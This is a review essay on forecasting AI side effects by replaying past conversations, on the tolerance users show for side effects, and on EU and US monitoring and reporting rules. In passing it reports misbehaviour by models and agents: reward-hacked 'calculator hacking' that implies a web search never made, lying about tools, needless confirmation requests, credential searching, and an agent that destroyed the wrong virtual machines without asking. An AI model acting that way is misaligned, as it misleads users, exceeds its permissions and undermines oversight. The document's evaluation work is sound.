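OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to test a chatbot called Deployment Simulation. Before release, the new model answers messages that people sent to its predecessor, and OpenAI counts how often the answers contain something unwanted. An A/B test can also supply enough replies to reveal a rare side effect, but some users have to experience it first. OpenAI treats the counts as forecasts because it can compare them with real traffic after release. In OpenAI's own study, the forecasts usually showed which problems would become much more or less common. But for the one model that OpenAI tested blind, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

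### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed account identifiers and personal details. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
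2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. For each kind on the list, a language model acting as a grader decides whether each reply is an example. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compares the rates.

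For example, someone may have asked the current model about a rash and then asked whether to see a doctor. The replay keeps both questions and the current model's first answer, and the candidate model answers the second question. OpenAI fixes the graders' instructions in advance, so nobody can adjust them later to make a forecast look better.

Because the messages are a random sample, the share of bad replies directly estimates how often users will get one. Ordinary evaluations can't provide this estimate. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 failed 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but only 0.038% of its replies in production contained hateful content. Models also recognise replayed conversations as tests less often than they do ordinary evaluations.

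### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI included conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

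The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, and several are typical moderate side effects. For instance, a model may ask for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, or claim to be working in the background when it isn't.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. OpenAI registered a first set of these on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team later found two mistakes in the figures it was comparing the simulation with. It reported the corrected results, although both corrections made the simulation look worse.

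### Where the 92% comes from

In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. The 13 cases are the comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, for example from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies or from 15 to 10.

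Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. In the 14 comparisons where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing. These errors matter little because changes that small don't call for a warning. For large changes in all the categories the researchers tracked, including those that Challenging Prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

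The gap between 12 and 7 comes from five comparisons, three of them about extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test could not show any change, and the researchers counted it as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. It was fair to count the extremism cases, because a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting, but OpenAI could fix that problem by writing harder prompts. Chance also affects the extremism comparisons more than the others, because extremist replies are so rare, at most about 5 per 100,000.

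Before release, a developer also can't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. Going by the rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in 10 of those, and in 7 the real change was also that large. A large predicted change is still useful as a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the real rate will change that much.

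The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% just after mentioning the 20 categories and omits the 13 comparisons, so a reader could easily think the figure is based on much more evidence than it is.

### How far off the rates were

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller:

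error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The ratio is more informative than the difference, because five extra cases matter much more when added to 10 than when added to 500.

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates vary so widely that any method that gets the rough order of the categories right will produce a high one. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts over a hundred times as often as it mentioned being in a test.

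The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
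| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative to simulation is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. By the paper's figures, both methods have a median error of about 1.5× over the 20 categories. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20, including 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times but only 3 of the other 9.

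The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct, so a few large misses can decide the result. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same. The simulation was more accurate than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't call this confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

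The assumption of no change did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, but it can never predict an increase in misbehaviour. The simulation predicted that lying about tools, which means misreporting a tool's output or inventing one, would roughly triple. OpenAI could have acted on that prediction before release.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production conversations. Because the model and the messages were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation's software and tools, or from chance. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a mismatch between their test software and the software that serves users, which they say they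 have since fixed.

Using old conversations caused less error, but for many categories the rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A developer should therefore use recent conversations and not treat a single week's rate as a fixed property of the model.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do sums but acted as though it had searched the web. The sum may well have been correct, but a user who sees a search will probably think the answer comes from a source. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

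To test whether a replay would have revealed the habit, the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release, ran their automated audit on the replies, and found that it would have caught the habit before release. This is the best evidence that replays can reveal new behaviours, because the habit first appeared with GPT-5.1 and so was not in the older conversations. But it is only one retrospective case, involving a fairly common behaviour, and Williams and colleagues describe it as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

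Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post explains what caused the habit or how the company tried to remove it. The habit persisted in the next two releases, at 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation had forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4. This 21-fold error was the largest for that model, and the researchers attribute it mainly to the simulation's software and tools.

OpenAI reports in its safety document for GPT-5.6 that it saw no calculator hacking in the simulated replies. This is encouraging, and the company had changed the simulation by then. But the earlier version had also made the behaviour look almost absent in GPT-5.4.

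### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether such researchers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

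OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of several newer models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× when OpenAI used its own recent traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat replays also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the rate in deployment.

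These are good results for data this old. Two thirds of the conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. But the averages obscure some large errors. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of their forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate, a range wide enough to include a forecast of 10 cases when there are really 100.

WildChat is least useful for forecasting behaviour that involves tools and long tasks, which its users could hardly ask for in 2023. The two researchers report that forecast errors in six such categories were about 37 times those in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. It seems safe to conclude only that forecasts for these six categories are much worse.

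Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judge honesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Graders can often tell from a reply that a model has claimed to finish work it didn't do, but it is much harder for them to tell that the model was unsure of an answer it gave confidently.

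Researchers can use a public collection of conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that generates its own conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

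No outside group appears to have replicated the main study. Anyone can replay conversations from WildChat, but only the developer can check the forecasts against production traffic, so the evidence that the method works still comes from the company that developed it.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools during one task, and the results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that OpenAI wants to predict. The company therefore has a second language model write the tools' responses.

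To test how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the tool simulator the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with newer models it was about 42%, so simulated runs can still be distinguished from real ones somewhat better than by chance.

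OpenAI has used the method on its own employees' coding tasks. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found a rise of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one real case, a user had allowed the agent to clean up three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it ran the destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

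OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal tasks. Graders flagged actions at this level of severity or above in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, though, which a developer looking only at the total would have missed. OpenAI adds that these results reflect use inside the company better than use by its customers, who give the model different tasks.

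### Forecasts that nobody could check

The last of the five steps, comparing each forecast with real traffic, distinguishes the method from other internal tests. This step has proved difficult outside the study. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts and called the procedure "still experimental". By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real traffic. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks.

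OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when it simulated both models with the newer method, it found no significant difference. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from the change in measurement. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old graders and simulation and running them again after release.

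OpenAI has still used the newer forecasts in deciding whether to release a model. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and decided that the rate was low enough to release the model. It had no such estimate for sycophancy in April 2025.

### Which side effects a replay can forecast

Replays work best for a side effect that is visible in a single reply, fairly common and easy for a grader to recognise. Goblin metaphors would have been an ideal case, because a program can count the word "goblin" in hundreds of thousands of replies. Flattery is also suitable if the grader can recognise it and nobody uses the user's approval as the measure. But someone has to decide to look for the side effect, and a harmless verbal tic might not count as one of the new kinds of misalignment that OpenAI's audit searches for.

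According to OpenAI, replaying conversations cannot detect effects rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/p rule, a developer would need 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing an effect of that frequency even once. At a billion replies a day, it would still occur 5,000 times daily. Effects that nobody has thought of must be more common to be detected. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real replies. Even then, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

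The grader's errors can go unnoticed because OpenAI uses the same grader to make the forecast and to check it later. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad, and the grader finds them all but also wrongly flags 20 good ones. The forecast and the later measurement will both be 30 per 100,000, three times the true rate. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused the grader to wrongly flag replies as containing invented facts. People have to read some of the flagged replies and some of the unflagged ones to catch such errors.

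Faults in the service around the model are also hard to forecast this way. A replay on correctly configured servers would not have revealed Anthropic's misrouted requests. Its caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour. A replay could have tested the 25-word limit in the system prompt, but the grader would have had to judge whether the code was worse, which is harder than spotting a banned subject.

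Replayed conversations contain only what people said to the old model, so they miss changes in how people use the new one. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, and if it can do new things, they will ask for them. This limitation may partly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, although the researchers don't analyse that category separately.

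Even a perfect forecast for that category would cover only replies that encourage reliance, not whether users become lonelier over the following months. Similarly, replaying an AI tool's output could not show that doctors search less carefully when they have the tool. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns of conversation instead of one and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. But its graders judge single replies, so this result is weak evidence about effects that build up in users over weeks.

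## What users tolerate and when they lose trust

Most people say they would put up with a mild side effect from a robot or a self-driving car, but their behavior depends on whether they notice it. They may give up a good system after seeing one mistake but keep using a worse one whose mistakes they can't see. Designers can use people's tolerance by letting a system do its job slightly less well to reduce harm, or by helping users rearrange its surroundings.

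### A survey about wet walls and bumpy rides

In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2021), Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein report a survey about the side effects of a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. The cleaner sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and braked hard at stop signs, which jerked its passengers. The researchers asked respondents whether they would tolerate these effects, how the effects would change their trust, and whether they would help the system avoid them. They also asked whether respondents would accept slightly worse performance, such as a longer route, to avoid the effects.

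The researchers recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and invited 300 of them to the main survey. They chose people over 30, who are less likely to answer carelessly for the money. They received 183 valid responses for each product. The percentages below come from *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), which analysed 180 responses for each product.

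| | Vacuum cleaner | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumpy rides, 57% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Say their trust is unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Say their trust may fall if the side effect continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would install something to reduce it | 74% | Over 92% |

The proposed installation was a protective sheet for the cleaner and, for the car, a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed. Of the people willing to install the sheet, 64% would also pay $10 for it, which is just under half of everyone who answered about the cleaner. Of those willing to install the sensor, 62% would pay $50, or about 57% of everyone who answered about the car. People were also generally willing to give the system feedback, which Saisubramanian calls the simplest way to help it, and to accept a longer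 route. They were more positive about the longer route for the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bad roads.

Tolerance depended on severity. The share of people who would accept hard braking was 31 percentage points lower than the share who would accept bumpy rides. Tolerance also varied between people. The average score for the cleaner was close to the middle of the scale, but about a third of respondents gave it only 1 or 2.

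The finding that trust falls if a system does not improve is limited because it rests on respondents' predictions, not on observed changes in trust. In the survey, 34% of respondents said their trust in the cleaner might fall, and 43% said the same of the car. This was the middle of three answers, between saying that the side effect did not change their trust and saying that they had no trust in the system's abilities, and it was easy to choose because it was noncommittal.

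The survey asked about imagined products, so it also can't show how people will feel the fiftieth time a wall gets wet. Respondents didn't have to spend the $10 or the $50. The car questions covered discomfort to its passengers, who get a ride in return, unlike the neighbours whom Waymo's cars woke at night. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran the survey to check two assumptions behind their design method, that users want fewer mild side effects and will help to reduce them. The results support both assumptions, but they don't show how long people would keep helping.

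### After a visible mistake

People may tolerate less in practice than they say they would. Saisubramanian, citing Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), writes that people may stop trusting a system and abandon it even if it does the task better than humans. The 2015 experiments started research on "algorithm aversion".

Abandoning a tool after one visible error can be a mistake. Suppose a person gets a task wrong one time in ten, and a tool gets it wrong once in its first 50 attempts. A tool as bad as the person would make one mistake or none in 50 attempts only about 3% of the time. The tool's record is therefore good evidence that it is better than the person, and a user who goes back to the person will probably get worse results.

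A single mistake sometimes justifies giving up on a system. A pocket calculator that once gives 5 for 2 + 2 is broken, no matter how many other sums it got right. A mistake that no competent person would make may reveal a general weakness, and the user can't tell from one example how far it extends.

It is reasonable for users to regain trust more slowly than they lose it. If a fault appears in one of every 20 tasks and the company says it has fixed the problem, a user who relies only on personal experience needs 59 tasks in a row without the fault to be 95% confident that it has become rarer. Few people will count that far, so most have to take the company's word for it. A company that first denied the fault, as some customers felt Anthropic had done with Claude Code, will have a harder time persuading them.

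Some users keep using a system they don't fully trust, but watch it closely. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who use AI agents that click and type on websites for them, to do things like order food, book tickets or send messages. The researchers searched Reddit, read 1,850 posts and kept 221 that described unintended consequences. They then interviewed 14 users for 30 to 40 minutes each.

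The agents misunderstood instructions, clicked on the wrong things, gave inaccurate results and handled their own errors badly. Some bought the wrong item or sent a message to the wrong person. Others asked for confirmation so often that they interrupted the tasks they were supposed to make easier. Users said the agents frustrated them, created extra work and raised privacy worries. They also lost trust, which made them less willing to use such agents. In response, users gave the agents narrower tasks, watched them work and stepped in when something went wrong, all of which took considerable effort.

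The study can't show how often any of this happens. The search terms included "mistake" and "fault", so the posts were bound to be about failures. Twelve of the 14 interviewees were men, and many worked or studied in technical fields. The researchers also asked participants to try their agents again before the interview to refresh their memories. Someone who had given up on an agent might not have bothered. The study is therefore better evidence of how people cope with an unreliable agent than of how many stop using one.

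Watching an agent closely can take more time than it saves. Suppose an agent saves ten minutes on each online order, and sending back a wrong order takes an hour. Watching the agent takes six minutes per order and prevents every mistake. If the agent gets 1 order in 20 wrong, returns take an average of three minutes per order, so the user saves seven minutes per order without watching and only four with watching. If it gets 1 in 5 wrong, returns take an average of 12 minutes per order, and using the agent without watching wastes time. Watching saves time only when the error rate exceeds 10%, but a user who has placed only a dozen orders has little idea what the rate is.

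### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted if a system performs as well as the user expects at what the user relies on it for. Users can trust a system too little or too much, and a survey that measures only how much they trust it can't show which.

Suppose one tool harms its user in 2% of uses and the user always notices. Another does the same kind of harm in 10% of uses, but the user notices only one case in 20. After 100 uses, 87% of the first tool's users have noticed at least one problem, compared with 39% of the second tool's users. If people leave when they notice a problem, the first tool will lose a larger share of its users than the second, which does five times as much harm.

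In hospitals, nurses notice false sepsis alerts and may come to distrust the true ones too. An endoscopist who relies too much on a detection tool gets no warning when an adenoma is missed. Users who prefer a flattering chatbot may get no warning of its faults either. Users can also be right to lose trust, as customers were when they noticed that Claude Code had become worse.

A company that tries to raise trust can do harm if it makes mistakes less visible instead of less frequent. It would learn more by checking whether users accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a tool gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. A user who accepts all 100 appears to trust it more than one who accepts 85 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, but the second makes better use of it as long as accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. To measure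 this, the company has to know which answers were wrong, so it can't rely on users' opinions alone.

### Trading some performance for less harm

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, turn tolerance into a number that they call slack, which is the amount of performance a system may give up to reduce its side effects. If a self-driving taxi's fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 10%, the taxi may take any route of up to 22 minutes, and it picks the one that does the least harm. Suppose it has three routes past puddles and pedestrians:

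| Route | Minutes | People splashed |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 6 |
| Ring road | 21.5 | 2 |
| Hill road | 25 | 0 |

With no slack the taxi takes the main road, with 10% it takes the ring road, and with 25% it takes the hill road.

The usual alternative is to combine everything into one score, which requires deciding how many minutes a splash counts for. The main road scores best if a splash counts for less than about 23 seconds, the hill road if it counts for more than 1 minute 45 seconds, and the ring road in between. Few people have a considered opinion on that number, but a passenger can easily understand a promise to arrive at most two minutes later.

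The promise has two drawbacks. The method uses as much of the slack as it needs for even a tiny improvement, so with 25% slack, the taxi would still take the hill road if the ring road splashed one person a year. It also rejects any route that exceeds the slack, so with 10% slack, it would reject a route of 22.1 minutes with no splashes. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and say that choosing the right slack is hard. They suggest showing users the results of several values and letting them pick.

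Their algorithm calculates the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. It finds the best plan, forbids every action that causes a side effect, finds the best plan again, and takes the difference. For the taxi this is 25 − 20 = 5 minutes. If forbidding those actions leaves no plan, the side effect is unavoidable and somebody has to set the slack by hand. In simulations of a robot pushing a box and a car driving past puddles, the slack needed to avoid side effects was typically within 15% of the cost of the task.

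The exact rule is stricter than the taxi example suggests. The system may take an action *a* in a situation *s* only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where Q is the total reward it can expect after an action, the maximum is over all available actions *a′*, δ is the slack, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The researchers set γ to 0.95, so each decision may use only 5% of the slack, or six seconds of the taxi's two minutes. This keeps the total loss within the limit however many small concessions the system makes. But it can also rule out the ring road, if a single turn commits the taxi to the whole extra 90 seconds.

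The system also has to learn which actions do harm, usually from people. The researchers simulated several kinds of feedback. The system learned fastest when a person stopped it at a bad action and specified a better one, but this requires constant supervision. It also learned well from 500 randomly chosen actions that a strict judge approved or rejected. A lenient judge, who objected only to severe side effects, taught it nothing about mild ones. This is a problem for the approach, because the survey suggests many users are lenient. If they don't object to a splash, the system will treat splashing as acceptable.

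The slack method fails in several other situations:

- The system can't detect what causes the harm. When the researchers removed puddles and pedestrians from the simulated car's description of the world, feedback about splashing did not help it much.
- The harm comes from a sequence of actions and can't be divided among them. One honk may be harmless, but a hundred in a night are not.
- Every way of doing the task causes the side effect, as when a rug covers the whole floor across which a robot must push a box.
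- The side effect is dangerous. The method puts the task first and harm second, and for a school bus with children getting off, that order is wrong.

A chatbot company could apply the same idea when choosing between versions of a model. It could take the versions whose user ratings are within, say, 2% of the best and release the least flattering one. It would need a measure of flattery that does not depend on the ratings, and would have to accept a slightly less popular product.

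### Rearranging the surroundings

If a robot drags a dirty box across a rug, its owner can move the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. It suits side effects that people discover after a system is in use, because the owner doesn't need access to the robot's software. Amazon did something similar to help its warehouse robots work, covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air conditioning units to blow sideways.

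In the researchers' method, the robot first plans its task and shows the owner some sample routes. The owner estimates the harm and, if it exceeds what they will tolerate, chooses the change with the highest value of

harm before − harm after − cost of the change.

The robot then plans again. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, or the change doesn't help, the owner undoes the change and tries another. In the simulation, the penalty is 5 points for each push across the rug, 0.2 per square for covering the rug and 0.4 per square for removing it. If the rug has ten squares and the box crosses three of them, the harm is 15 points. Covering the rug then gains 15 − 2 = 13 points and removing it gains 15 − 4 = 11, so the owner should cover it. The robot's route does not change, because its plans never took the rug into account.

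In the box-pushing simulation, at most five sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the damage, even when every route crossed the rug. For a simulated car that drove fast over potholes, trying every available change eliminated the bumps after ten sample routes, but trying only four changes left some bumps.

The pothole example also shows that the formula leaves out the time drivers lose. It deducts 2 points for filling a pothole but only 0.5 points per pothole for lowering the speed limit. Both prevent the bump, so the lower limit always scores 1.5 points better, even if thousands of cars use the road. Only the slack protects drivers. The simulation penalizes driving slowly twice as much as driving fast, so a slack of 25% allows a car that sticks to its route to spend at most a quarter of it under the lower limit. When a change affects many users, the person choosing it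 should count their lost time against it.

Environment shaping works only if people control the surroundings and can predict what the system will do. A homeowner can move a rug, for example, but a pedestrian can't repair the road. Some changes require special skills, and permanent ones may obstruct other robots or cause new side effects when the same robot does a different job. Shaping also moves work and expense from the company to its customers. Respondents may have been willing to buy a $10 sheet, but the manufacturer of a cleaner that sprays the wall should arguably supply one.

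Zhang and colleagues report that some users of web-browsing agents run them on isolated systems, which limits what the agents can damage. This protects the user's files even if the agent never improves, but it can't stop an agent with access to a shopping account from ordering the wrong thing. Users also asked for standard restrictions and better permission controls, which only the developers can build into the agents.

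## Who has to monitor and report side effects

No general rule in the European Union, California or New York requires a company to report a moderate side effect of an AI system. Their AI laws mostly require reports only of death, serious injury or comparable harm, so they would probably not have required OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their accounts of the flattery, the goblins and the degraded answers. Older US rules for vehicles and medical devices also cover some faults that have not yet hurt anyone.

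### What practitioners told NIST

In a study published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026, Rao and colleagues set out to record what makes monitoring difficult. Officials from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts attended their three workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments, and excerpts from the 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. The questions in this table come from the study, and the side effects are illustrative examples.

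| Kind of monitoring | A question it answers | A side effect it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Has the model gone stale? | Claude writing worse code |
| Operational | How fast is the system, and how often is it down? | Requests going to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | How well do people and the AI work together over time? | Doctors searching less carefully |
| Security | Is the model trying to subvert its monitoring? | A coding agent looking for credentials it doesn't need |
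| Compliance | Does use of the model follow the acceptable-use policy? | Robotaxis passing stopped school buses |
| Large-scale impacts | What happens to people outside the system? | Robotaxis delaying an ambulance |

Operational and compliance monitoring came up least. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the reverse was true of security. Human factors also has the longest list of unsolved problems, with six, which Rao and colleagues suggest may mean researchers have neglected it. Flattery, emotional reliance and lost skill all fall under human factors, so this least developed kind of monitoring may be the most important one for detecting moderate side effects.

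Many participants did not know what to measure, how to measure it or where to send the result. One was unsure where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, customers lack access to the models' internals, and trade secrets and privacy promises prevent them from sharing this information. Asking users directly is of limited help because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

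Participants also described weak incentives. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and a company that reports an incident risks bad publicity and lawsuits while its competitors benefit from the information. Experts are scarce, human review is expensive, and one participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study.

The study doesn't measure how common these problems are, and it imposes no duty on anyone. NIST's announcement of the study, *New Report*, invites comments on how the institute can best support monitoring.

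### Monitoring plans and serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Having many users does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk.

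Article 72 requires these providers to run a post-market monitoring system. SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan*, an unofficial copy of the text, defines this as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, to spot any need for immediate correction or prevention. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, according to *Article 72*, another copy of the text. This analysis would also make sense for robotaxis that honk at each other in a depot, but the article does not cover road vehicles.

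A monitoring plan can include mild effects, but a provider has to report only serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, under which an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
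- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm adds that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance but published only a draft that autumn. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. Nearly every side effect described so far would fit one of these categories, but most would not qualify as serious incidents because they did not lead to any of the listed harms.

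Fundamental rights may be an exception. The definition requires harm to health or property to be serious but does not use that word for breaches of rights. Suppose an update makes a hiring tool slightly less likely to recommend women. Each woman who applies loses only a small chance of a job, but under the definition's wording the provider might still have to report the change as discrimination.

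Article 73 of the AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) sets the deadlines for reporting. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

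The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that wants to roll back a faulty version within hours should therefore notify them first and keep a copy of the version it is replacing.

### When the EU duties begin

The dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

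| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| General start date of the AI Act, which covers Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's guidance and voluntary template for monitoring plans | By 2 September 2027 |
| Classification and main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
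| Compliance of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 |

It is unclear whether anyone has had to report under Article 73 since August 2026. The amendments did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date stands. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, concludes that both duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. On this reading, the amendments brought both duties forward by a year for these products.

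But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amendments also exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption appears to cover any system in use today. Following the tracker's reading is the safer choice for a provider, but the text better supports the later dates.

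Under the amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, instead of a national authority (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Office passes the information to the country where the company is based.

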